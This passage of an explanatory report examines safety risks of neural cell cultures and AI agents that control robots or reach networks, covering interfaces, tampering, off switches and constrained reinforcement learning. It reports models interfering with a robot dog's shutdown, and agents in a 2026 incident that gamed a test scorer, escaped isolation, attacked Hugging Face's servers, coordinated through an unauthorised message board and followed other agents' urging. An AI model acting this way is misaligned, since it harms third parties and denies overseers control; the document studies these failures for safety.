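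These resets let training continue after hundreds of mistakes, but they also hide how serious each mistake would have been. In the simulation, every collision leads to one log entry and two seconds of training pulses. In a laboratory, one collision might scuff a table leg, while the next might knock over a burner and start a fire, causing damage that later improvements in steering could not undo.

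A low collision rate in simulation isn't enough to show that a real robot is safe. The designer also needs to know which collisions would cause irreversible damage, and whether the robot could have one before it learns to avoid them. A foam wall around the training area protects against such damage much better than faster learning does.

### Force and reach

The worst that a mistake can do depends heavily on the machine that carries it out. If a robot of mass *m* stops over a distance *s* when it hits somebody, the average force is:

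force = *mv*²/(2*s*)

The same culture could make the same error while steering a light robot or a heavy one, but the heavy robot would hit with more force. A 1-kilogram robot that hits something at 1 metre a second and stops within 1 centimetre exerts an average of 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. At the same speed and stopping distance, a 100-kilogram robot exerts 5,000 newtons, about the weight of half a tonne.

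The harm a device can do also depends on how far its effects reach. An arm that is bolted to a table and extends 50 centimetres can't touch a person 2 metres away, however capable its controller is. A gas valve barely moves, but opening it can affect everybody in the building.

A crude learner with a powerful actuator can therefore be more dangerous than a capable one with a weak actuator. The speed limit in Tessadori's formula is also a real protection, because the culture could not turn the wheels faster than *v*max, whatever it had learned. But the learner's abilities matter much more when it can extend its own reach, for example by opening a door, picking up a tool or changing the software that limits it.

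### Robots run by language models

Tests of artificial systems give a better idea of what happens when the controller is more capable. *Butter-Bench* (2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner and gave them six household tasks, most of them parts of delivering butter to someone. Each model tried each task five times. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of its 30 attempts (40%), while people averaged 95%. Some models drove the robot down stairs, even though they could discuss stairs perfectly well. Models have improved a lot since then, so the score is out of date, but the failures still show that a model able to discuss a hazard may not avoid it when it controls a device.

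After finding in tests on a computer that language models interfered with shutdown, Palisade Research ran a similar test with a robot dog. A model controlled the dog on patrol, and a person could press a button to shut it down. The model interfered with the shutdown in three of ten trials on the real dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. With only ten trials on the real dog, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the lower figure doesn't show that a physical body made the model less likely to interfere.

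The model could do this because it had access to the code behind the button as well as to the dog's legs. None of the neural cultures described here had similar access. The software only let their spikes change a wheel speed or trigger a turn. If a culture controlled the same robot dog through such a narrow interface, it would have far fewer ways to cause problems, but the dog would weigh just as much and could still hurt someone by walking into them.

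## What changes when a learner is connected to the internet

A robot dog's controller can only hurt people the dog can reach, but a network lets the same controller act on machines anywhere. Neural cultures have already controlled machines over a network in two art projects. The first, MEART, linked rat neurons in Atlanta to a distant robotic arm that made drawings. *MEART* (Bakkum, Gamblen and colleagues, 2007) describes a closed loop in which the neurons' activity moved the pneumatic arm and electrical pulses gave the culture feedback on the arm's behaviour.

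Its successor, Silent Barrage, connected another culture in Atlanta to 32 robots in an art gallery on a different continent. According to *Closed-Loop, Multichannel Experimentation Using the Open-Source NeuroRighter Electrophysiology Platform*, a web server in the laboratory passed the neurons' activity to a computer in the gallery. The firing rate at two neighbouring electrodes set how high each robot climbed on its column. The connection let the culture act in the distant gallery, but only by moving the robots up and down.

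### Three kinds of connection

"Connected to the internet" may mean that users operate a biological computer remotely, that it receives data from the network, or that its outputs act on the network. The risks differ in each case.

*Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) describes FinalSpark's Neuroplatform, which users can operate remotely. Besides sending pulses and reading spikes, a user's program can take photographs, run the pumps that supply nutrients, and switch on an ultraviolet light that releases dopamine or other chemicals into the fluid around the organoids.

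In one demonstration, a 13-line program stimulated an organoid 240 times over five hours and released dopamine as a reward when the pulses produced more spikes. The number of spikes generally rose, but Jordan and colleagues say a single experiment can't show that the rewards caused this. The demonstration does show that a program can test and reward living tissue for hours without a person making any of the decisions.

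Remote operation doesn't by itself let a culture affect anything outside the laboratory, because its spikes reach the user as data.

Data can also travel from the network to the culture. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* (2026) used pulses to represent touch and ran all its experiments through the Neuroplatform. Jordan and colleagues also list a University of Bristol project that stimulates organoids with data from an artificial touch sensor. A culture can learn the wrong thing if somebody alters this data on the way.

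The outgoing connection matters most for safety. In Silent Barrage the culture's outputs moved robots, but an output could also send a message, place an order or change a setting on a machine.

A customer who operates a culture remotely can connect its output to other systems without the laboratory's help. For example, someone who rents a culture to study its spikes could write a program on their own computer that forwards the spikes to a trading account or a drone. The laboratory would see only an ordinary experiment unless it asked what the customer was doing with the data.

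The customer may also know very little about neurons. Cortical Labs advertises its cloud as a way to build technology on living neurons without a specialised laboratory. A graduate student programmed the company's CL1 to play Doom during a hackathon, and Kagan told Spichak this was a good example of what people with little experience can build in 7 to 10 days. FinalSpark has been more selective. In 2023 it accepted 8 of the 36 academic groups that proposed projects, although Jordan and colleagues give limited capacity, not security, as the reason they can't admit more.

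### Whether something without a body can do harm

A common reassurance about software is that it can't hurt anyone because it has no body. The same could be said of neurons in a dish.

A learner connected to the internet can reach people, money and machines. It could message a technician and persuade them to turn off an alarm, pay to hire somebody, or send a command that opens a valve. A person or machine still has to do the physical work, but the learner doesn't need a body of its own. The neurons in Silent Barrage, for example, moved 32 robots.

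A system without a body depends on people and machines to act for it, and they may not do so. A technician might ignore its message, a bank might block its payment, and a valve might open only with a key. This protection is real but incomplete, because people sometimes believe false messages and many machines carry out any command from an authorised account.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) distinguishes people who deny that AI is dangerous from sceptics who accept some danger but doubt its extent, though it treats most scepticism as mistaken. Claiming that a system without a body can do no harm is denial, and one counterexample refutes it. A sceptic could claim instead that such a system can do less harm than one with a body. This is often true, and certainly true of today's neural cultures, because their interfaces give them few ways to affect anything.

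Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also argue that even a benign machine is dangerous if a malicious person controls it. A person could use a remotely operated culture to control something harmful whether or not the culture had learned anything.

### Ten bits a second

A narrow interface limits how much information can leave a culture. Suppose the interface software reads ten choices a second, each between two options such as left and right. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, so the culture's output is at most:

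10 choices per second × 1 bit per choice = 10 bits per second

A message of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, contains 8,000 bits and would take at least 800 seconds to send, or just over 13 minutes.

The culture that searched for food on a simulated grid was much slower. It chose one of three moves every two to four seconds, and each choice could carry at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. At one move every two seconds, it would need at least 2.8 hours to send the same message.

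Errors reduce the rate further. If the software misreads a two-way choice with probability *e*, the most information that each choice can reliably carry is:

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

At an error rate of 10%, each choice carries about 0.53 bits. Ten choices a second therefore carry about 5.3 bits a second, and the message takes at least 25 minutes.

This formula comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and assumes a constant error rate. Schottlender and colleagues point out that biological computers don't fit his model of an unchanging channel, because the tissue adapts. The 25-minute figure is therefore only a rough guide. The 800-second minimum doesn't depend on how the tissue behaves, because ten two-way choices can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sequences.

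The limit of 10 bits a second comes from the interface software, not the neurons. The Neuroplatform takes 30,000 16-bit readings a second from each of an array's 32 electrodes, or about 15 million bits a second in total. Most of this is noise, but the limit would no longer apply if an engineer sent the raw recording over the network instead of ten simple choices.

Even when the limit applies, it is weak protection, because the number of bits measures only how many alternatives an output can select between, not what happens after the selection. Suppose the interface software already holds the 8,000-bit message and a list of 10,000 addresses. The culture can then send the message to everyone on the list with a single choice, which takes a tenth of a second rather than the 800 seconds needed to write the message.

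The culture could also select "send" by accident. If the culture makes ten choices a second and the software wrongly reads one in 10,000 as "send", the software will send the message by mistake about once every 17 minutes on average.

The low output rate makes it hard for a culture to produce something long and new, such as a working computer program. A program of a million bits would take more than a day to produce, and the culture would have to learn which bits to produce. But if the program already exists and one output can start it, the low rate gives almost no protection.

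### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's language models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit security flaws. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet, but they found a way to connect.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its customers' data or how its products worked.

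The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate. The news agency AFP reported that nearly 700 agents joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and didn't know they were hacking. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's fuller account in August supports the claim that the agents were looking for answers but casts doubt on the claim that they didn't know they were hacking. The agents continued the attack after one of them described it in its recorded reasoning as "arguably unauthorized".

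METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a partial check on OpenAI's account. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheating. OpenAI says this effort was pointless, because the agents were trying to get past a check that its own version of the scorer didn't have.

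OpenAI identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour that contributed to the attack:

- **Reward hacking.** This is another name for specification gaming. Complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and the training strengthened it.
- **Persistence.** The agents rarely gave up. Before the attack, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.
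- **Unauthorised communication.** Agents left notes in places where other agents could find them. OpenAI believes this grew out of training that had taught agents to work in teams.
- **Borrowed goals.** Agents didn't consistently distrust requests from other agents. The recorded reasoning of one agent said it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline of six minutes.

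People also missed chances to stop it. An agent first left a note for others on 12 May, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the staff leading the response didn't know how significant the message board was. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents had begun running code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI considers the attack as much a failure of alignment (the match between the agents' aims and its own) as of security.

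Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. The stated cause was an error in how the tests were set up. Both companies had relied too much on the barrier between their tests and the outside world.

### What carries over to neurons

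The attack required the agents to read and write code, understand documentation and leave notes for one another. No neural culture has shown any of these abilities, so the attack is weak evidence of what a culture would do with a network connection. But some of the attack's causes were unrelated to language or code.

| What happened at OpenAI | Whether it could happen with a neural culture |
|---|---|
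| Training strengthened cheating | Possibly, because a teaching signal strengthens whatever earns it, but no case is on record |
| Agents persisted with tasks they couldn't solve | Partly, because a closed loop keeps sending feedback until somebody stops it, but the culture has only a few actions to try |
| Agents opened their own channel of communication | No evidence, because cultures have exchanged signals only where engineers linked them |
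| Agents followed other agents' requests | Not in this form, which depends on language |
| Staff missed early warnings | Yes, because this depends on the staff and not on what they are supervising |

Cortical Labs has already linked cultures deliberately in HIVE, its system of 15 CL1s. New Atlas reports a test in which cultures guided a character through a grid to a target. The best single CL1 reached about 40% of the maximum score, and several CL1s that jointly chose each move reached about 70%. When the company divided the task between specialist groups of cultures, the score rose to about 80%. A Deep Q-Network, a conventional learning program, scored 32%. These are the company's preliminary results against only one program, so they don't show that neurons are better at such tasks than software in general.

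HIVE also keeps working if one group of neurons stops responding, which makes it more reliable but means that disconnecting one misbehaving culture might not stop the system. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with its agents. It rebuilt the service that had hosted the message board, which wiped the board, but an agent set up a new one on the day the rebuilding finished. HIVE should be much easier to stop, because its links are part of a design that the operators understand and can switch off.

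### When a language model acts for a culture

A language model could give a neural culture some of the abilities it lacks. Half of such a system already exists, since FinalSpark's language model runs experiments on organoids. In FinalSpark's setup, the model controls what happens to the tissue.

A language model that controls an organoid's stimulation could raise its own score in a way that harms the tissue. Jordan and colleagues describe a search through 342 combinations of electrodes and pulse settings to find which produced the most spikes in the next 200 milliseconds. Suppose a researcher asked a language model to teach an organoid to respond more strongly, and scored the model by the same spike count. The model might turn up the current. The score would rise although the organoid had learned nothing, and the researcher might not notice without checking which settings the model had used.

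The opposite arrangement, in which the culture directs the model, would be more dangerous on a network. For example, a culture might sort sensor readings from a chemical store into "normal" and "leak". When the answer is "leak", a language-model agent decides what to do, and it has permission to email staff, order supplies and close valves. The culture produces one bit, but the agent may turn it into several pages of instructions and a dozen commands. What the two can do together depends on the agent's abilities and permissions, so it can't be judged from a limit of 10 bits a second on the culture.

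The agent could also make a random error look like a considered judgement. If a stray spike produced the answer "leak", the agent might turn it into a clear and convincing warning. The staff wouldn't see the spike, and they would probably trust the warning more than a flickering light on a panel.

If developers trained the language model and the culture on the same score, the model would probably do most of the learning, as the decoder tended to do in Cole's Doom project. If random answers worked as well as the culture's, the system would have the same risks as an ordinary language-model agent.

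No published project appears to have let a language-model agent use a network on behalf of a neural culture. But the agents and the cultures are both already available, and connecting them would mostly be ordinary programming.

### Tampering from outside

An outsider could make a safe system dangerous by interfering with it. In 2009 Tamara Denning, Yoky Matsuoka and Tadayoshi Kohno used the term "neurosecurity" for protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of neural devices. They were concerned with protecting the person using the device. A neural culture has no patient, but an intruder could still steal its data, alter its signals or stop it working.

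Even brief access to a culture's stimulation might be enough to change it, and an operator can't restore living tissue from a backup. Jordan and colleagues took 100 short recordings of an organoid's activity, stimulated one electrode for half a second at 20 pulses a second, and then took 100 more. A simple statistical program distinguished the earlier recordings from the later ones with 95.5% accuracy. This is only one experiment, and it had no matching organoid that received no pulses, so some of the change could have been ordinary drift. The result still suggests that about ten pulses can detectably change an organoid's later activity.

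The Neuroplatform's stimulator can deliver up to 2.5 milliamps, 125 times the highest current that Jordan and colleagues list for experiments. If only software keeps the current at or below that level, anyone who can change the software can send stronger pulses, which could have greater effects.

An intruder could also corrupt the data without changing the stimulation settings. If somebody swapped the signals for "clear" and "blocked" while a culture was learning to steer, successful training would teach it to steer into obstacles. The Neuroplatform's research groups keep their programs private but share a database, so false records could affect more than one experiment.

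Life support is the most direct target, since stopping it could kill the cells. The Neuroplatform's pump moves 15 microlitres of nutrient fluid a minute through a chamber that holds 170, enough to replace the fluid about every 11 minutes. Software controls the pump, but cameras watch the chambers, and a program alerts a person on site if it detects an overflow or bubbles. FinalSpark can replace organoids with about an hour's downtime, but whatever the old ones had learned is lost. Jordan and colleagues describe these controls in detail but don't discuss how to protect them from intruders.

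Linking several cultures protects against some faults but not against tampering with software they share. Suppose seven cultures each identify a symbol correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority will be right about 97% of the time. But if an intruder alters the software that turns the symbol into pulses, all seven may receive the same wrong input and agree on the wrong answer.

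Someone who wanted to misuse a robot would probably ignore the neurons and take over the interface software, which could drive the robot directly even if the culture were dead. Ordinary computer security therefore matters more for a connected device than anything specific to living tissue.

The intruder might be an AI agent. OpenAI's agents searched services unrelated to their task for anything useful, and such a search could reach a laboratory that puts neural cultures online.

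No published report appears to describe an outsider tampering with a neural culture's stimulation, training data or life support. This is only weak evidence that the defences work, because few cultures are online, almost none control anything valuable, and a company could have failed to notice or disclose a break-in.

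## How living tissue and software differ as sources of risk

An intruder who copies a trained program gets everything it has learned. Nobody can copy a neural culture this way, because what it has learned is stored in the physical state of its cells and their connections. A culture is therefore much less able to spread than software, but its owner also has no backup.

### Copying and restoring

In the grid experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the same task to a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that uses a small artificial neural network to estimate how much reward each move will bring. The network had eight units between its inputs and outputs. If its only input was the odour reading, everything it learned fits into 43 numbers, with 16 leading into the eight units and 27 leading out to the three moves. At four bytes each, the numbers take up 172 bytes.

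Even large neural networks are easy to copy. A language model with 100 billion numbers of two bytes each fills 200 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit a second can transfer in about 27 minutes. If such a program escaped its owner's control, switching off the original would not stop the copies. Any fault in the original would be in every copy. But the owner can send a correction to all the copies they control, or restore a version that passed its tests.

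The owner of a culture can do none of this. Laboratories do freeze neurons, but Zhou and colleagues froze theirs as loose cells, before they had formed a network on the chip. After thawing a batch, they used it only if more than 90% of the cells were alive, then let them mature for 60 days. If a culture learned something dangerous, a replacement grown from frozen cells would take about two months to mature and would be untrained.

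Resetting a culture between tests is difficult. Zhou and colleagues gave theirs two minutes' rest between trials but say they can't rule out effects from earlier stimulation. A programmer can completely reset an artificial neural network by reloading its initial weights.

Some biological computers keep most of what they have learned in software. Technology Networks' *Researchers Train Living Brain Cells To Perform a Pattern Learning Task* reports that researchers at Tohoku University and Future University Hakodate got rat neurons to produce waves and more complicated signals by adjusting the program that combines the neurons' activity into an output. In the Braille experiments, a conventional algorithm learned to identify letters from the responses of organoids that weren't taught anything themselves. New Atlas' *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* reports that the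 algorithm was 61% accurate with one organoid and 83% accurate with three combined.

An intruder could steal either program, but it would probably work badly with another culture because that culture's neurons respond differently. For the same reason, restoring an old program may not restore the old behaviour if the tissue has changed.

Neurons in a CL1 could still play the racing game Mario Kart after training on other tasks, according to Al Bayan's *خلايا دماغية للإيجار* (2026), which relays a report in *Nature*. This unpublished result may not show that the neurons remembered the game. The team had used a method that normally trains the output program, so the tissue may only have stayed stable enough for the old program to keep working.

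### Finding out what a system has learned

An engineer can read every number in an artificial network, change one, and run the same input again. Large networks are hard to understand even with this access, but it allows experiments that nobody can do on a culture of living neurons. The CL1 has 60 usable electrodes for about 200,000 neurons, or about one for every 3,300. FinalSpark's organoids have eight electrodes each, according to National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*.

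Each neuron is also complicated. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to imitate a single human pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. The attempt took an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers.

Hill calls an organoid a "profound black box", and using more electrodes only partly solves this problem. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, used 1,024 channels to record cultures playing Pong. Activity in different parts of the network became more strongly correlated from the first two minutes of play to the last two, but not during rest. This shows that the network reorganised, but not what rule it learned. The researchers also could not see the physical connections because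 the chips were opaque.

An engineer therefore has to judge a culture by its behaviour. To be 95% confident that fewer than one move in 1,000 causes a serious accident, the engineer would need to observe about 3,000 moves without one, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. With the best settings in the grid experiment, each move and its feedback took 6 to 12 seconds, so the test would last 5 to 10 hours. An engineer testing software could finish sooner by dividing the moves among many identical copies, and the result would apply to all of them. The result for the culture would apply only to that culture, and the feedback would keep changing it during the test.

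Results are hard to repeat even with good equipment. Zhou and colleagues tried 1,296 combinations of settings on 26 cultures and found 12 that consistently led to learning. But those settings also worked on different cultures in later sessions, so an engineer can reuse them, although each new culture still has to learn the task.

### Speed, size, energy and lifespan

| Property | Neural culture | Software | Effect on the risk |
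|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 to 12 seconds per move, with feedback, in the grid task | Can simulate many moves a second | Slow learning gives people more time to notice a problem |
| Size | About 200,000 neurons in a CL1, or 10,000 cells in a Braille organoid | From a few dozen adjustable numbers to many billions | Cell counts are a poor guide to ability, since a tiny program can learn the grid task |
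| Power | About 28 to 33 watts per CL1 in a rack | Depends on the program and hardware | Cheap operation would let people run more learners |
| Lifespan | Up to six months in a CL1 | No fixed limit | Cell death limits how long a bad habit lasts, but each replacement needs new tests |
| Upkeep | Nutrients, gas, warmth and waste removal | Electricity and working hardware | A culture can't survive outside its equipment, but can die while in control |

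Jacobs reports that a rack of 30 units uses 850 to 1,000 watts. Nearly all of that electricity goes to the equipment around the neurons. A human brain runs 86 billion neurons on about 20 watts, so if the neurons in these units use as much energy as those in a brain, 200,000 of them use roughly 0.00005 watts. *Beyond Silicon* likewise says that life support offsets the energy advantage of living tissue.

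The same equipment could support more cells in a larger culture, so the balance might improve. But Zhou and colleagues say a fair comparison isn't yet possible, because engineers rate conventional computers by arithmetic operations that neurons don't perform.

### Learning from fewer games

Cultures are slow, but they may need fewer attempts than software to learn a task. Khajehnejad and colleagues compared the Pong cultures with three deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, which use rewards to train artificial neural networks. One was a DQN, and the other two, Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), directly adjust how likely the program is to choose each move.

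The cultures played an average of 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the researchers gave each algorithm 70 rallies. They trained each one 150 times from different random starting points and compared the averages with 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells. They repeated the comparison with three kinds of input for the algorithms: a 40-by-40-pixel image, the positions of the ball and paddle, and the ball's position in a form similar to what the cultures received.

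In the last 15 minutes, both kinds of culture had longer average rallies than all three algorithms, whichever input the algorithms used. Only the cultures' rallies became significantly longer during the session. The results were closer on other measures, and with the ball's position as input, for example, A2C had a higher share of long rallies than the human cells did.

The comparison has weaknesses. The sessions came from only 24 cultures, so they were less independent than 150 separately trained networks. The paper describes the algorithms' second kind of input as only the change in positions between two frames, which would show how the ball was moving but not where it was. Several of the researchers work for Cortical Labs, which would benefit from a good result.

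When Khajehnejad and colleagues trained the image-based algorithms for tens of thousands of games, all three overtook the cultures. A culture would need about four days of nonstop play at its usual rate to complete 20,000 games. Nobody has shown that a culture would keep improving for that long, and the Pong cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session.

Learning from few attempts and reaching a high final level are different abilities. A simple learning curve shows why:

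score after *n* games = *A*(1 − e^(−*n*/*k*))

*A* is the highest score the learner can reach, and *k* sets how many games the learner needs to get near that score. Suppose a culture has *A* = 2 and *k* = 20, while an algorithm has *A* = 10 and *k* = 5,000. After 70 games, the culture scores 1.9 and the algorithm 0.14. After 20,000 games, the culture scores 2 and the algorithm 9.8. These numbers are invented, but the Pong results show the same pattern.

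The grid experiment gave a similar result over a short period. The best cultures scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN in one long episode and 1.25 times as much over five short ones. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to match them. The DQN was still a weak baseline, because a program could do well at this task without learning, by stepping forward when the odour was strongest ahead, turning left when it was strongest to the left, and otherwise turning right. Zhou and colleagues left out such programs because they wanted to compare learners.

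Some researchers in the field don't aim to beat software. David Haussler, one of the leaders of the cart-pole study, says its goal is brain research, not replacing robot controllers (Jacobs, *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem*).

Learning in fewer attempts would make a robot in a real room safer by reducing collisions, but the robot could also pick up a bad habit before anyone had seen much of its behaviour. The owner of a software system can avoid many of these collisions by training it in simulation, and can then copy the result to every robot. Each cell culture would have to be trained separately.

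### Would a brain-like system be safer?

Some people hope that intelligence based on the brain would be safer because it would resemble our own. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a careful version of this argument. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, work out what others mean, and cooperate. These abilities depend partly on the brain, which evolution shaped so that people could learn from a society and take part in it. If researchers understood which features of the brain support these abilities, they could build them into AI systems.

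*Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that superhuman intelligence modelled on the brain "solves the alignment problem and the control problem by avoiding them entirely", provided it arrives before other AI of human level. The post defines such intelligence by how it is organised rather than what it is made of, so it includes software copies of human brains, which would be as easy to copy as any other program. A neural culture doesn't fit the definition, because its living neurons are not organised like a brain.

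The argument also depends on human intelligence being safe. Mineault and colleagues point out that people fight wars, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate. Bad people do limited damage partly because others can unite against them and because even dictators eventually die. Neither limit might apply to a far more intelligent mind that never aged, however human it was. Making a brain that intelligent would also mean changing it, and nobody knows whether it would stay kind.

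Copying a brain's starting structure isn't enough either, because even identical twins can turn out very different. Mineault and colleagues so recommend copying selected features, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate. This approach is sensible, but it gives no reason to trust neurons grown in a dish.

A CL1 has about one neuron for every 430,000 in a human brain. Patel and colleagues say that engineered cultures don't fully reproduce the brain's organisation into specialised parts and levels. They also say biological networks have "evolutionary pre-training", such as an inborn ability to detect threats. But that ability relies on senses and brain circuits that a flat culture doesn't have.

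A cell culture learns only from electrical pulses. It has no body, so it can't learn what being hit feels like. It has also had no childhood in which adults corrected it, and no society to reward it for kindness or punish it for cruelty. Engineers could give it a robot body and train it for longer, but the cells in a CL1 last six months, while a human childhood lasts about 18 years. For now, the main effect of the cells being human may be that users trust them more than they should.

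### Life support as an off switch

Neurons in a dish need constant care, so withdrawing it would seem to be a natural way to shut them down. RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»* (2026) reports that technicians in Singapore feed the cells sugar, micronutrients and substances that control acidity every three days, and that a mixer supplies carbon dioxide, oxygen and nitrogen.

This dependence protects against escape, because a culture can't copy itself to another machine. But it makes a poor emergency stop, since the cells normally go three days between feeds and a missed feed wouldn't stop them immediately. Cutting off their oxygen should work sooner, but no published test appears to measure how long a culture would keep controlling a device afterwards. A robot moving at 1 metre a second would travel 60 metres during a one-minute delay, and dying neurons might fire erratically before they stop.

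Even then, a minimum wheel speed above zero, or interface software that has learned to drive, could keep the robot moving.

Operators may also hesitate to use an off switch that kills the cultures. Suppose an accident would cost $100,000, and replacing the cultures in a rack would cost $20,000. Judged by cost alone, killing them is worthwhile only if the chance of an accident is above 20%. If pausing an ordinary program costs $10 in lost time, pausing it to prevent an equally costly accident is worthwhile at any chance above 0.01%, and 2,000 false alarms would cost only as much as one that killed the cultures.

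Life support can also fail by accident. A wheeled robot can usually stop safely if its controller dies, but a drone in flight can't. Cutting power to a robot's motors is a much better emergency stop than shutting off life support, because it works whether the neurons are alive or dead and doesn't harm the culture.

### If the culture's interests mattered

Killing a culture could also become morally contentious. Experts don't think present organoids are conscious, so few people would object to killing one to protect a person. The decision would be harder if later cultures could suffer or enjoy anything, because they might then have moral status, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake, as a dog's do.

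The problem would be less severe for software with the same moral status. An engineer could save the program, stop it and restart it later, so switching it off needn't destroy anything. Nobody can pause a living culture this way. There is also no established way to remove one learned behaviour from a culture and leave the rest of the network intact. Drugs or strong stimulation might disrupt what the culture had learned, but they could also injure it.

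If stopping the machine required killing the culture, a technician who saw a robot heading for a colleague might hesitate, or need permission from an ethics committee. With a separate switch for the motors, the technician can stop the robot at once, and others can decide later what to do with the culture.

That later decision could still be difficult, because the owner might have to choose between paying to keep a dangerous culture alive with nothing to do and killing it to save money. With current cells the dilemma lasts six months at most, but longer-lived tissue would prolong it.

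Even if the culture had moral status, that wouldn't always be a reason not to kill it. If the unpredictable pulses used in training were unpleasant, continuing the training could be worse for the culture than a quick death. Anyone who objects to shutdown therefore has to explain what the culture would gain by staying alive.

People may also object to a shutdown for other reasons. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the neurons used for Doom came largely from cells donated by Cortical Labs' founder, Hon Weng Chong, though not from his brain. Some people might be reluctant to kill neurons grown from the cells of someone they knew, even without any sign that the neurons could suffer. A company could also cite a culture's welfare to delay a shutdown that would cost it money. This would be harder to do if anyone present could stop the machine without harming the cells.

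## Ways to limit what a connected learner can do

A switch that cuts power to a robot's motors can stop the robot without harming the cell culture, but somebody has to press it in time. Engineers can also limit what a system learns, which commands it can give, how much force its machine can apply and what it can reach over a network. These limits guard against different failures, so a connected learner needs several of them.

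### Practising in simulation, then stopping the learning

A simulation lets a learner make its early mistakes without hurting anyone. If the sample-carrying robot would hit something 300 times before it drove well, all 300 collisions can happen on a computer. The robot can still fail in situations the simulation left out. For example, if every simulated door is opaque, the robot will have no practice with glass doors when it enters a real building. Engineers can randomly vary the simulated lighting, floors and sensor faults, but they still have to think of what to vary.

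An engineer can then stop the learning before the robot starts work. With an artificial network, this means no longer updating the numbers set by training. The network in use is the one that passed the tests, and it can't learn a new habit from a lucky accident or an intruder's false data. But it keeps any bad habits from training, and the robot can't adapt when a wheel wears down.

### A limit on average harm

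Constrained reinforcement learning builds a limit into the training. The designer defines a reward for doing the task and a separate cost for doing harm. Training then looks for a policy π that solves this problem:

maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*c(π) ≤ *d*

*J* is the expected total reward, *J*c the expected total cost and *d* the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gives the general form, which allows several costs, each with its own limit. Unlike with the earlier points table, the designer doesn't have to decide how many metres of travel one collision is worth, and a high reward can't make up for breaking the limit.

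The standard constraint, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets out, limits the expected (average) cost, so it can still allow serious failures. Suppose a serious failure has a cost of 1 and the limit, *d*, is 0.01. A policy that fails in one run in a hundred meets the limit exactly. Over 1,000 runs it will fail about ten times, even though the training worked as the designer specified. The chance of at least one failure in the first 100 runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

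Training can also produce a policy that uses up the whole allowance. Suppose a fast route earns 10 and causes an accident 2% of the time, while a slow route earns 8 and causes none. The best policy within the limit picks the fast route at random half the time, which earns 9 on average and causes an accident 1% of the time, exactly the limit. Setting the limit *d* to zero would rule this out, but in a real building it might also rule out any movement.

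The limit may not hold during training either. A common method turns the problem into this one:

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: *J*(π) − λ(*J*c(π) − *d*)

Here λ is the weight of the penalty. The program alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which tends to rise when the policy breaks the limit, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. In the example, the slow route becomes the better choice only when λ passes 100, because 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8. If λ starts at zero and rises by 10 after every 100 runs over the limit, the robot makes 1,000 fast runs and has about 20 accidents before λ reaches 100, which is acceptable in a simulation but not in a real corridor.

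### Why the learning algorithm matters when someone presses stop

In an earlier example, a learning program came to avoid a technician who kept stopping its robot. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), worked out how to prevent this. They call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the behavior that would be best with no further interruptions.

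In one example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time. When it rains during a trip, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, the robot earns an average of 0.5 per trip, less than it earns for sorting. It therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

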